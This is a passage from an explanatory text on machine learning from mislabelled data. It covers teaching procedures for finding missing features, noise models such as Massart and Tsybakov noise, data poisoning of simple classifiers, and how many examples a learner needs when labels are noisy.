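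Suppose a mycologist starts with no features and labels one white mushroom poisonous and another edible. The learner can't tell them apart, so the two form an invalidation set. Both labels are right, so the mycologist adds smell as a feature. The next mushroom smells pleasant, but the mycologist clicks "poisonous" by accident. This label conflicts with the one on the earlier edible mushroom, which also smells pleasant, and the mycologist finds the mistake by checking the two.

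The order matters because a new feature can let the learner fit a wrong label. If the two mushrooms in the second conflict differed in stem height, the mycologist could have resolved the conflict by recording it, and the learner would then have reproduced the false label. Unnecessary features can also increase the number of examples needed to teach the correct rule. Meek and colleagues show that for nearest neighbour, one badly chosen feature can make this number grow roughly in proportion to the number of objects. An ideal teacher never needs more than d + 1 examples for a linear learner with d sufficient features.

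The procedure can still take a lot of work. If ten features suffice for a linear rule but 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the teacher makes twelve checks per round and is certain to correct at least one label each time. The worst case is therefore 50 rounds, or 600 checks. Software that ranks suspect labels can direct the checking, but somebody still has to decide which labels are wrong.

### Evidence from outside the data

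A teacher might label 100 mushrooms that have the same description, 80 as poisonous and 20 as edible. The table compares three explanations for this split and the results to expect from further checks.

| Explanation | Truly poisonous | Labels that change if the same teacher looks again | Labels that a perfect second teacher disputes | Feature that would separate the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
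| The teacher is right and smell is missing | 80 | 0 | 0 | Smell |
| The teacher slips at random, 20% of the time | 100 | About 32 | 20 | None |
| The teacher always mistakes old specimens for edible ones | 100 | 0 | 20 | Age |

Asking the same teacher again exposes random errors. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored the subjectivity of 250 texts twice, and their first and second scores correlated only moderately. But a teacher repeats systematic errors, so a stable answer may still be wrong. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator marked up the grammar of medieval Latin texts and labelled many of the same word sequences again weeks or months later. The labels agreed in 99.3% to 100% of cases. The annotator, who also wrote the paper, points out that this doesn't show that a second annotator would have agreed.

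A second teacher can catch mistakes that the original teacher repeats. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and had them explain each answer. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations anonymously, including their own. They upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 answers, while at least two of the three other annotators upheld 1,601. Of the 153 "neither" answers that failed either check, 92 were caught only by the other annotators. Annotators would probably have caught even fewer of their own mistakes if they had just been asked the question again, without reading one another's reasoning.

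People giving second opinions can also make the same mistake as the first annotator. One annotator thought a statement that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents contradicted the claim that they can cost $5. That annotator later withdrew the answer, but two of the other three accepted it. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), a majority vote of three retinal specialists detected 88.1% of moderate or worse cases of diabetic eye disease. The panel identified the other 11.9% only when it worked towards a consensus. Because that consensus was also the standard of truth, the study couldn't detect any mistakes that remained in it.

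Another approach is to show a teacher only what the learner sees. If the teacher can still label the objects correctly, the features are sufficient. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 Wikipedia discussion comments to two groups of labellers, only one of which also saw the preceding comment and the discussion title. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%), judging nine toxic only with context and four toxic only without it. Some of these differences may reflect ordinary disagreement between labellers, since no two groups labelled the comments under the same conditions. A larger study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), found the opposite overall tendency in 10,000 posts, with labellers who couldn't see the preceding post calling posts toxic more often. If the teacher fails, the features may still be sufficient,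 because the teacher may not know how to interpret them. For example, a doctor may be unable to diagnose a disease from a table of gene readings even if the table contains enough information to do so.

Adding the suspected feature is the most direct test, but the result can mislead whether or not predictions improve. Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave their classifiers the preceding comment and found no evidence that it helped, probably because too few comments depended on it. A feature can also improve predictions of the labels by helping the learner reproduce the teacher's mistakes. If the mycologist always misjudges old mushrooms, recording age lets the learner predict every label, including the 20 false ones. More data from the same teacher would not reveal the problem, because the labels would contain the same mistakes.

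When the true outcome later becomes known, it can show whether the teacher sees something that the features omit. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding and matched 1,000 pairs who were identical on the nine features of a standard risk score. In 44 pairs, doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it. If they had relied only on the nine features and chance, they would have been right about half the time.

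The same doctors made the correct decision for only 55% of patients. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was correct for 79%, but it missed 27% of the patients who needed care, while the doctors missed about 1%. So a teacher can make more mistakes than a simple formula and still have information that the formula lacks. The test can't detect information that both the doctors and the formula lacked, and it doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, as hospital treatment may. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose decisions are meant to change what happens to students.

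### Limits and later tests

Meek's scheme allows only one label per object, so it cannot use the repeated and second opinions that best distinguish the explanations in the table. Meek notes that this restriction is easy to relax. It is harder to give up the assumption that a teacher can correct a mislabelled example when shown it. Meek acknowledges that this assumption may fail, for instance when the teacher is unsure of the target concept. The procedure then does harm, because a mycologist who re-examines an old mushroom and confirms the wrong label will then add a feature, and may well choose the mushroom's age.

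*AnchorViz* (Chen, Suh and colleagues, 2018) used part of the scheme to study a classifier for web pages about cooking. The team deliberately removed 25 of the classifier's 37 features, and it misclassified 943 of 3,691 pages outside its training set. They then added each misclassified page in turn to the training set and retrained. The classifier still got 886 of the 943 wrong, which the team attributed to missing features. The other 57 were boundary errors. Sampling pages near the decision boundary was a poor way to find missing features. In that sample, 47.8% of pages were misclassified, but only 8.7% were misclassified because of missing features. Of 16 people who explored the pages with a visual tool, 15 found missing-feature errors at a higher rate than any of the automatic sampling methods.

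The retraining test worked as Meek described, but Chen and colleagues took the labels they treated as correct from a web directory edited by volunteers. A page in the wrong category could also have stayed "misclassified" after retraining, and Chen and colleagues would have counted it as a missing feature.

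## How are labelling mistakes modelled?

Features and labels alone can't show whether a teacher erred, so theories of learning from noisy labels begin with a probabilistic assumption about the teacher, called a *noise model*. In the scheme Diochnos uses, an object x is drawn at random and given its correct label c*(x). A coin is then tossed, and an error becomes possible if it lands heads; otherwise the example stays as it is. The models differ in the coin's bias and in what happens after heads. For now, we assume that the features determine the correct label, so x can denote both an object and its features.

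### Random slips

In *random classification noise*, the coin has the same bias for every object, and heads always flips the label:

y = c*(x) with probability 1 − η, and y = 1 − c*(x) with probability η, where η < ½.

Random classification noise models a teacher who knows the right label but sometimes gives the wrong one by accident. In Angluin and Laird's example, a customs official occasionally overlooks a smuggler's stash, or arrests an honest traveller because somebody else hid contraband in the luggage. They exclude an error probability of η = ½ because the labels would then contain no information about the true rule c*. Above ½ the labels are informative again, but they agree with the opposite rule more often than with the true one.

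The model also assumes that only the labelling is faulty. Angluin and Laird point out that a noisy transmission line would violate this assumption, because it could change the object's description as well as its label.

With more than two classes, a label can be wrong in several ways. The simplest extension of the two-class model is *uniform noise*, in which each label has a fixed probability of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes.

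### Confusable classes

*Class-conditional noise* has a separate error rate for each true class, η₊ and η₋, as with the optimistic teacher. In Frénay and Verleysen's example, a medical study uses a biopsy to label patients. A biopsy is too invasive for the healthy comparison group, so they get a less accurate test and their labels are more likely to be wrong.

The usual condition is η₊ + η₋ < 1, or equivalently 1 − η₊ > η₋, which means that a positive object is more likely than a negative one to receive a positive label. One of the rates can therefore exceed ½, as with the optimistic teacher, whose rates are 0.6 and 0.

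The condition can fail even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 mushrooms are poisonous, η₊ = 0.95 and η₋ = 0.1. Only 18.5% of the labels are wrong, but the teacher labels 10% of the edible mushrooms "poisonous" and only 5% of the poisonous ones. Frénay and Verleysen warn that labels in a rare class can be very unreliable despite a low overall error rate.

For many classes, a *transition matrix* T lists all the rates. Its entry in row i and column j is

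Tᵢⱼ = Pr( y = j | c*(x) = i ),

so each row adds up to 1. Suppose a collector sorts chanterelles, false chanterelles and fly agarics, and confuses only the first two. The rows might be (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying each row by the share of that class shows how common each mistake is. If 50% of the specimens are chanterelles and 10% are false chanterelles, then chanterelles with the wrong label make up 10% of the collection and mislabelled false chanterelles only 3%, even though an individual false chanterelle is more likely to be mislabelled.

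### Difficult and borderline objects

A transition matrix gives a perfect chanterelle and a half-rotten one the same chance of being mislabelled. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, argue that real labels are more likely to be wrong when an object's features are poor or misleading. In *instance-dependent noise*, the error rate η(x) varies from object to object. With no limit on η(x), a teacher could give any labels at all, so each usable version of this model adds a restriction.

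The *constant-partition noise* model divides pairs of an object and its true label into a fixed number of regions and gives each region its own mislabelling rate, usually below ½. It would apply if three mycologists of different skill each labelled the mushrooms in a different part of a wood.

*Massart noise* lets every object have its own rate, up to a common bound:

η(x) ≤ η_b < ½ for every x.

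Massart noise describes an expert who finds some mushrooms harder to identify than others but always does better than guessing. The name comes from a 2006 paper by Massart and Nédélec. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) traces an equivalent model to work by Sloan in 1988.

An expert may be reduced to guessing near the boundary between two classes. *Tsybakov noise* allows this as long as few objects are affected. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, state the condition with two constants, A > 0 and α between 0 and 1:

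Pr( η(x) ≥ ½ − t ) ≤ A t^(α/(1−α)) for every t with 0 < t ≤ ½.

Suppose mushrooms above a certain stem height are poisonous, and their distances from this boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 5 cm. A mycologist's error rate is ½ at the boundary and falls linearly to 0 at 5 cm. The rate is at least 0.4 for the 20% of mushrooms within 1 cm of the boundary, and at least 0.49 for the 2% within 1 mm. A fraction 2t of the mushrooms has an error rate of at least ½ − t, so the condition holds with A = 2 and α = ½. A smaller α allows more objects with nearly random labels.

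*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes how these models are nested. Random classification noise is Massart noise in which every object has the same noise rate. Massart noise satisfies the Tsybakov condition for a large enough A, because no object has a noise rate between η_b and ½.

*Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) goes further by allowing any noise rate near the boundary, even above ½. It limits the rate only where an object clearly belongs to one class, and the limit tightens as the class becomes more certain. An older model, *boundary-consistent noise*, requires the rate itself to fall steadily with distance from the boundary. Neither model suits every difficult object. Frénay and Verleysen note that labels may also be unreliable for unusual objects, because the expert has seen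 few like them. For example, a mycologist may struggle to recognise a rare species even if its features place it far from any boundary. Massart noise can cover such a species, provided the mycologist is right more than half the time.

### Errors chosen by an adversary

In *malicious classification noise*, the coin again has a fixed bias η < ½, but when it lands heads an adversary chooses the label, right or wrong, and may base the choice on earlier examples. The adversary stands for the worst pattern the errors could follow and need not be a real person. For example, the model covers an annotator who loses concentration at random moments and then repeats the previous label.

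Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos treat this kind of adversary as another description of Massart noise. If the adversary flips the label of x with probability q(x) when the coin lands heads, the overall flip rate is η(x) = η q(x), which is at most η. The two models are equivalent only if the adversary ignores earlier examples. Diochnos lets the adversary use them and therefore keeps the models separate.

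In *malicious noise*, a coin is flipped for each example, and on heads an adversary can replace the whole example, including the object. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume that this adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target concept, the distribution and the current state of the learning algorithm. Their motive was partly practical, since hardware faults may be rare but can garble data unpredictably.

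Ten mushrooms show how the models differ. Their stems are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 cm tall, and those taller than 5.5 cm are poisonous. The coin lands heads for the mushrooms of 1, 3 and 9 cm. In order of height, with 1 for "poisonous" and changed labels in bold, the learner receives:

- 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 without noise;
- **1** 0 **1** 0 0 1 1 1 **0** 1 under random classification noise, which flips all three labels;
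- **1** 0 **1** 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 under malicious classification noise, if the adversary flips two labels and leaves the third.

Under malicious noise, the adversary can replace the three mushrooms with three others, each 5 cm tall and labelled "poisonous". Suppose the learner considers every rule of the form "poisonous if taller than t". The true rule disagrees with three labels after the random flips and two after the adversary's flips. In both cases, any rule that classifies these ten mushrooms differently disagrees with more labels. After the replacements, the true rule disagrees with three labels, while the false rule "poisonous if taller than 4.5 cm" disagrees with one.

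### Noise and poisoning

*Data poisoning* is the deliberate corruption of training data. Diochnos distinguishes it from noise, where chance determines which examples can be corrupted and nobody sets their number in advance. A poisoner chooses the examples, up to a fixed budget. With a budget of one label, a poisoner could change the 5 cm mushroom to "poisonous", and all ten labels would then fit the false 4.5 cm rule. Random noise could flip the same label, but in a larger sample it would usually leave most mushrooms of that height correctly labelled, whereas a poisoner could use the whole budget to mislabel them.

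Authors differ on whether to treat adversarial errors as noise. In *nasty noise*, an adversary sees the complete sample and then chooses which examples to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies it as a noise model, whereas Diochnos classes it as poisoning. Frénay and Verleysen exclude malicious errors from their survey.

A faulty program can have the same effect as a poisoner. The script that marks every "non-toxic" mushroom as poisonous has an error rate of 1 on those mushrooms. Massart and Tsybakov noise rule this out. So does malicious classification noise, because the coin flips leave the adversary unable to change most labels of any kind of object. Diochnos suggests class-conditional noise for *pseudo-labels*, which an earlier model assigns to unlabelled objects and which may be wrong more than half the time in some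 regions. Class-conditional noise fits if the model misses, say, 60% of all poisonous mushrooms regardless of their appearance. If its errors are concentrated on one species, a poisoner who targets that species is a closer description.

### The apparent noise of a lossy mapping

Correct labels can also fit these models if the features don't fully determine the label. In the wood where the record contained only colour, 30% of the brown mushrooms were poisonous and 20% of the red ones were edible, so their correct labels disagree with the majority rule, "brown is edible, red is poisonous". This is Massart noise with a bound of 0.3, even though the mycologist made no mistakes.

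The apparent noise rate at a description z is min(p(z), 1 − p(z)), as in the formula for the Bayes error, so it never exceeds ½ and equals ½ when the classes split evenly. The usual Massart condition excludes an even split, but *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) allows a bound of exactly ½. The models also require the majority rule to belong to the class of rules under study, which a lossy mapping does not guarantee.

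The Massart and Tsybakov models assume that the probability of a wrong label is at most ½. When the teacher is fallible, the labels can't confirm this assumption. If a teacher called 90% of red mushrooms edible, the error rate would be 10% if all red mushrooms were edible and 90% if they were all poisonous, but the labels would be the same in both cases.

Cheng and colleagues allow for a lossy mapping and a fallible teacher together. They let both rates depend on the description and require η₊(z) + η₋(z) < 1. Even under this condition, the majority label can be wrong. If the optimistic teacher labelled the red mushrooms, 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of them would be labelled "poisonous", so the majority label would change to "edible". If the two rates are equal at each description, the majority label stays correct.

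### Three groups of noise models

Frénay and Verleysen grouped noise models by adapting a scheme from the statistics of missing data. In a survey about income, answers are missing *completely at random* if a computer fault deletes some of them. They are missing *at random* if older people skip the question more often and the survey records everyone's age. They are missing *not at random* if people skip the question because their income is high.

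For labels, Frénay and Verleysen call errors completely at random if they are independent of both the features and the true class, at random if they depend only on the true class, and not at random if they also depend on the features. The analogy with missing survey data is loose, because the survey records people's ages but a learner doesn't observe the true class. Diochnos uses the same three names but puts every model whose errors follow fixed probabilities into one of the first two groups, and reserves "not at random" for adversaries.

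| Model | Main condition | Possible source of the labels | Group under Frénay and Verleysen's definitions | Group in Diochnos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Same rate η < ½ for every object | Annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button | Completely at random | Completely at random |
| Class-conditional noise | η₊ + η₋ < 1 | Different medical tests for patients and controls | At random | At random |
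| Constant-partition noise | One rate per region, usually below ½ | Several mycologists, each with part of the wood | Not at random if regions depend on features | At random |
| Massart noise | η(x) ≤ η_b < ½ | Expert who finds some objects harder | Not at random | At random |
| Tsybakov noise | Rates near ½ only on a limited share of objects | Expert who guesses at the boundary | Not at random | At random |
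| Malicious classification noise | Adversary chooses the label with probability η < ½ | Annotator with unpredictable lapses | Outside the survey | Not at random |
| Malicious noise | Adversary replaces the example with probability η | Equipment that garbles whole records | Outside the survey | Not at random |

A method advertised for noise "at random" may therefore not handle borderline objects, depending on whose definition its designers used. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) follows Frénay and Verleysen, and suggests that random slips by crowd workers are probably easy to fix, while errors on objects people find hard to classify seem harder.

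In 2014, Frénay and Kabán wrote that it was not yet clear which of the three groups was most realistic, or when. In 2021, Zhang, Zheng and their co-authors cited evidence that errors in real data sets are unlikely to be independent of the features. They attributed the disappointing practical performance of many methods with theoretical guarantees to the assumption of independence.

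## How many more examples does a noisy teacher cost, and when is no number enough?

Random classification noise is probably the least realistic noise model, but it has the most exact theory. If a teacher flips each label with the same probability η < ½, a learner can still find a good rule by empirical risk minimisation, and a short calculation gives a sufficient number of examples. Errors that depend on the class or the object require further assumptions. With some kinds of error, no learner can find a good rule, however large the sample.

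### Random flips preserve the order of the rules

A hypothesis h can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the label is right and h is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − η) × clean risk, or the label is wrong and h is right, which happens with probability η × (1 − clean risk). The sum is

noisy risk = η + (1 − 2η) × clean risk.

Since 1 − 2η is positive, a hypothesis with a lower clean risk also has a lower noisy risk. The true rule has a clean risk of 0, so its noisy risk is η. The careless teacher in the first wood flipped 5% of the labels, and the rule "everything is edible" had a clean risk of 10%. That rule's noisy risk is therefore 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, which matches the 140 disagreements in 1,000.

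If the same teacher flipped 40% of the labels, the true rule would have a noisy risk of 40% and "everything is edible" would have a noisy risk of 42%. The true rule would still have the lower risk, but the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 2. Learning from randomly flipped labels takes more examples because a smaller gap is harder to detect.

The identity holds for every hypothesis, even when the class doesn't contain the true rule. It also helps with choosing a learner's settings, such as the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour method. Practitioners usually compare settings on labelled examples held back from training, and those labels are noisy too. Cannings and colleagues point out that this comparison needs no modification under random flips, because the setting with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. They warn that this direct relationship no longer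 holds when the noise rate varies.

### Counting the examples

Angluin and Laird used the identity to calculate how many examples are enough. Suppose the class contains N rules, one of them true, and call a rule bad if its clean risk is ε or more. The true rule has a noisy risk of η and a bad rule has a noisy risk of at least η + ε(1 − 2η), so the two risks differ by at least g = ε(1 − 2η).

The learner doesn't know these noisy risks, but it can estimate each one by the rule's rate of disagreement with the sample. If every estimate is within g/2 of the correct value, the true rule has fewer disagreements than any bad rule, and empirical risk minimisation can't choose a bad one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate for a single rule misses by g/2 or more with probability at most 2e^(−mg²/2), where m is the number of examples. There are N rules, so the chance that any estimate misses is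 at most N times this. Requiring that to be at most δ gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²).

Here η_b is a known upper bound on the noise rate η, with η_b < ½. The learner can use η_b in place of η because overestimating the noise only increases the number of examples needed.

With 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,100 examples if η_b = 0, 5,900 if η_b = 0.2 and 53,000 if η_b = 0.4. The size of the class matters much less. With η_b = 0.2, increasing the number of rules from a thousand to a million raises the number of examples only from 5,900 to 9,700. Diochnos explains that for infinite classes, the *VC dimension*, with some logarithmic factors, replaces ln N. The VC dimension is the largest number of objects that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules with ten features, it is 11.

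The figure for η_b = 0 looks suspicious, because a learner with perfect labels needs only (1/ε) ln(N/δ), or about 100 examples. The extra factor comes from the proof, which estimates every noisy risk separately. It is more efficient to compare each bad rule directly with the true one. The two rules differ on a share d ≥ ε of the objects, and only those objects affect the comparison. The bad rule can tie or win only if the teacher has flipped at least half of their labels. For K such objects, a standard bound on coin tosses limits the chance of this to sᴷ, where s = 2√(η(1 − η)). Averaging over the possible values of K gives (1 − d(1 − s))ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε(1−s)m). It is therefore enough to have

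m ≥ ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − s)),

with η_b in place of η when the learner knows only the bound. If there is no noise, s = 0 and the formula reduces to the one for perfect labels.

| Upper bound on noise rate | Examples, estimating each risk separately | Examples, comparing rules directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 5,900 | 500 |
| 0.4 | 53,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.45 | 212,000 | 19,800 |

Angluin and Laird report that Laird had found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For classes of VC dimension d, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalises this result to order d/(εΔ²) examples, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the distance between the noise rate and ½. Lower bounds by Simon and by Aslam and Decatur show that no method can avoid the dependence on 1/(εΔ²). A slightly biased coin is hard to detect for a similar reason. Halving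 Δ roughly quadruples the number of examples needed.

All these figures concern information only, not the computing time needed to find the rule with the fewest disagreements.

### Estimating the noise rate

A learner is seldom given its teacher's error rate, but if labels are flipped at random, it can estimate the rate from the data. The true rule disagrees with a share η of the labels and every other rule disagrees at least as often, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample is close to η. The difficulty is deciding how large the sample must be. If η is 0.49, an estimate with an error of 0.02 may not show that the rate is below ½.

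Angluin and Laird solve this by testing a series of upper bounds on the noise rate, starting with 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16, each halving the distance to ½. For each bound, they draw a new, larger sample and find the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the sample's labels. They accept it if this rate is below the bound by a safety margin, which starts at 1/8 and halves each time.

Suppose the true noise rate is 0.2, again with 1,000 rules and δ = 0.05. In the version Diochnos gives, the first round uses 362 examples. The lowest disagreement rate will probably be near 0.2, but the procedure accepts the guess of 0.25 only if this rate is below 0.125. The second round uses 1,534 examples and accepts the guess of 0.375 if the lowest rate is below 0.3125, which it almost certainly is.

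The resulting bound, η_b = 0.375, is safe but loose. The first formula for the sample size gives about 34,000 examples with η_b, compared with 5,900 with the exact rate. Diochnos proves that the distance from η_b to ½ is at least a quarter of the distance from the true rate to ½, so using η_b multiplies the sample size by at most 16.

The procedure works only if the hypothesis class contains the true rule. In the wood where the record omitted smell, it would wrongly count the whole Bayes error of 26% as the teacher's error rate.

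### When one class has more errors

If the noise rate depends on the class, ranking rules by their error on the noisy labels can give a different order from ranking them by their true error. For a poisonous mushroom, which belongs to the positive class, the right answer disagrees with the label with probability η₊, and the wrong answer with probability 1 − η₊. Compared with the right answer, missing a poisonous mushroom therefore adds 1 − 2η₊ disagreements on average, and calling an edible one poisonous adds 1 − 2η₋.

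The optimistic teacher had η₊ = 0.6 and η₋ = 0, so missing a poisonous mushroom lowered the expected number of disagreements by 0.2. The rule "everything is edible" therefore improved its score by missing all 100 poisonous mushrooms.

If both noise rates are below ½, every mistake adds disagreements with the noisy labels on average, so the true rule still has the lowest noisy risk. But noise can reverse the ranking of two imperfect rules, which matters when the class doesn't contain the true rule. Suppose η₊ = 0.4 and η₋ = 0, and a learner must choose between a rule that misses 30 poisonous mushrooms in 1,000 and one that raises 10 false alarms. The first rule makes three times as many mistakes but has the lower noisy risk, because its mistakes add only 30 × 0.2 = 6 disagreements on average, while the second rule's add 10.

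*Balanced error* does keep its order. It is the average of two error rates, one for truly positive objects and one for truly negative ones. Its noisy version averages the disagreement rates on objects labelled positive and objects labelled negative. Let α be the share of positive labels that are wrong and β the share of negative labels that are wrong. Suppose a rule answers "positive" on a share a of the truly positive objects and b of the truly negative ones. Under class-conditional noise, it does so on a share (1 − α)a + αb of the objects labelled positive and βa + (1 − β)b of those labelled negative. The difference between the two shares is (1 − α − β)(a − b). Since the clean balanced error is ½ − ½(a − b), it follows that

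noisy balanced error = ½ − (1 − α − β)(½ − clean balanced error).

The factor 1 − α − β is positive whenever η₊ + η₋ < 1, so it preserves the order. The optimistic teacher labelled 40 mushrooms "poisonous", all correctly, and 960 "edible", including 60 that were poisonous. The true rule disagrees with none of the "poisonous" labels and 6.25% of the "edible" ones, so its noisy balanced error is about 3.1%. "Everything is edible" disagrees with all of the "poisonous" labels and none of the "edible" ones, so its noisy balanced error is 50%. A learner that minimised this measure would choose the true rule.

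However, the forager may not care about balanced error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 mushrooms in a wood are poisonous. A rule whose only mistakes are missing 10 poisonous mushrooms has a balanced error of 5%, and a rule whose only mistakes are 45 false alarms has a balanced error of 2.5%. The first rule is better by plain error, because it makes 10 mistakes instead of 45. Class-conditional noise preserves the ranking of rules by balanced error, so a learner has to know more about the noise rates to rank them by plain error.

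### When errors depend on the object

Cannings and colleagues allow both rates to vary with the description z, and also allow the description to leave the true label uncertain. As before, p(z) is the share of objects with description z that are truly positive. Writing p, η₊ and η₋ for the values at z, the share of positive labels satisfies

noisy share − ½ = (1 − η₊ − η₋)(p − ½) + ½(η₋ − η₊).

The majority label is correct if this has the same sign as p − ½. The first term has the right sign as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. The second term can reverse the result if the teacher favours one class. Cannings and colleagues therefore require η₊ + η₋ < 1 and

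(η₊ − η₋) / ((2p − 1)(1 − η₊ − η₋)) < 1

at every description where the classes don't split evenly.

In the wood with only colour recorded, 80% of the red mushrooms were poisonous. If a teacher calls 30% of the poisonous red ones edible and makes no other mistakes, the ratio is 0.3/(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.71, and 56% of the red mushrooms still get the label "poisonous". If the teacher misses 40%, the ratio is 1.11, the share falls to 48% and the majority label becomes wrong. Neither teacher errs more than half the time on any class, but the second teacher's bias is enough to change the majority label because the missing feature leaves the true label uncertain. When the features determine the label, p is 0 or 1 and the conditions require only that the teacher be right more than half the time about every kind of object. When the error rates are equal at each description, the second term disappears.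 Cheng and colleagues attribute the proof for that case to Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan.

Preserving the majority label ensures only that the best rule for the noisy labels is also the best rule for the truth. A learner with finite data gets close to the best rule without reaching it, so the theory also has to translate a small excess in noisy risk into a bound on clean risk. Suppose η₊ + η₋ never exceeds 2ρ, where ρ < ½, and the ratio above never exceeds some a < 1. Cannings and colleagues prove that

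excess clean risk ≤ excess noisy risk / ((1 − 2ρ)(1 − a)),

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest risk achievable by any rule. For the red mushrooms and the teacher who misses 30%, the denominator is 0.7 × 0.286 = 0.2, so the excess can grow fivefold. The denominator limits how far noise can shrink the majority at any description, which later work calls relative signal strength.

Any method that approaches the lowest noisy risk as the data grow will therefore approach the lowest clean risk too, even without information about the noise. Statisticians call such a method consistent. The k-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a majority vote among the k training objects most similar to the new one, is consistent if k grows with the sample but becomes a vanishing fraction of it. The vote is essential because a rule that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour also copies any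 error in that label. If the features determine the true label, this rule's clean risk under random flips approaches η as the data grow.

*Support vector machines* are consistent under the same noise conditions. The version that Cannings and colleagues study fits a flexible curved boundary, penalising examples on the wrong side of it as well as excessive complexity. The proof also requires the features to be bounded and the complexity penalty to shrink at a suitable rate as the sample grows.

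Linear discriminant analysis usually isn't consistent, even when labels are flipped at random. It places its boundary using the centres, spread and sizes of the classes, and wrong labels distort all three. For two bell-shaped classes with the same spread, Cannings and colleagues show that the boundary approaches a line parallel to the best one as the training data grow. The two lines coincide if the classes are equally common. Otherwise, they coincide only at one particular separation between the classes for each noise rate, where the distortions cancel. At any other separation, more data won't correct the boundary.

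In theory, randomly flipping a fraction η of the labels multiplies the variance part of a nearest-neighbour classifier's excess risk by 1/(1 − 2η)². The bias part is unchanged because the neighbours are no further away. With five features and 10% of labels flipped, the excess risk in large samples is about 1.22 times as high as with clean labels if k is adjusted for the noise.

Wrong labels can even help. Suppose 60% of the objects with a certain description are positive, and the teacher is influenced by appearances. The teacher mislabels 13% of the negative ones, because they look positive, but only 7% of the positive ones. The share of positive labels is then 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.13 = 61%. This majority is slightly larger than the 60% that correct labels would give, so a vote among neighbours is more likely to be right. In one such case, Cannings and colleagues calculate that the excess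 risk falls by 8%, and their simulations agree well. The benefit requires features that leave the true label uncertain, because if they determined it, every wrong label would be a vote for the wrong class.

### When more data makes things worse

A large sample cannot compensate for a teacher who is usually wrong about some kind of object. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of object, a and b, both truly positive. The teacher mislabels 60% of kind a, which makes up 10% of the objects, and 48% of kind b, which makes up the rest. The true rule, "everything is positive", has a noisy risk of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.492. The false rule, "only b is positive", has a lower noisy risk of 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.472.

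The average noise rate is below ½, but the false rule fits the labels better. If the learner has to choose between these two rules, only the objects of kind a affect the choice. The false rule matches more labels than the true rule about 63% of the time with ten of these objects, and about 97% of the time with 100. A small sample gives the learner some chance of finding the true rule by luck, and more data from the same teacher shrinks that chance toward zero.

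Vladimir Vapnik had already shown in 1982 that minimising disagreements works when the error rate varies between objects, but his aim was to find the rule that best predicts the teacher's labels. As Angluin and Laird point out, this may not be the rule behind the correct labels. A low noisy risk on new examples doesn't show that a rule is correct, since the false rule here would score better than the correct one on those too.

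### An adversary who can only change labels

The sample size that suffices when labels are flipped at random also suffices for malicious classification noise, in which an adversary chooses the labels of randomly selected examples. Diochnos proves this, building on work by Sloan.

The argument starts with a sample in which every label whose coin came up heads is wrong. If the sample is large enough, the true rule probably has fewer disagreements with it than any bad rule does. The adversary can only correct some of the wrong labels. Each correction removes one disagreement from the true rule. It also removes one from any bad rule that gives the right answer on that object, and adds one to any bad rule that gives the wrong answer. The true rule's lead over each bad rule therefore stays the same or grows by two with each correction.

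When the class contains the true rule, the same argument covers Massart noise, which is equivalent to an adversary of this kind who ignores earlier examples. Empirical risk minimisation therefore needs no more examples under Massart noise than the bound gives for random flips when every object has the highest flip rate.

This protection depends on the errors being random. Diochnos contrasts random noise with a poisoner, who chooses which labels to change and can defeat empirical risk minimisation by changing only slightly more than ε/2 of them. Suppose a learner sorts 1,000 mushrooms into 50 groups of 20 and gives each group its majority label. A poisoner who flips 11 labels in each of five groups changes 55 labels, or 5.5%, and makes the learner wrong about 10% of the mushrooms. If 40% of the labels were flipped at random instead, the majority would still be right with enough examples in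 each group.

### An adversary who can replace whole examples

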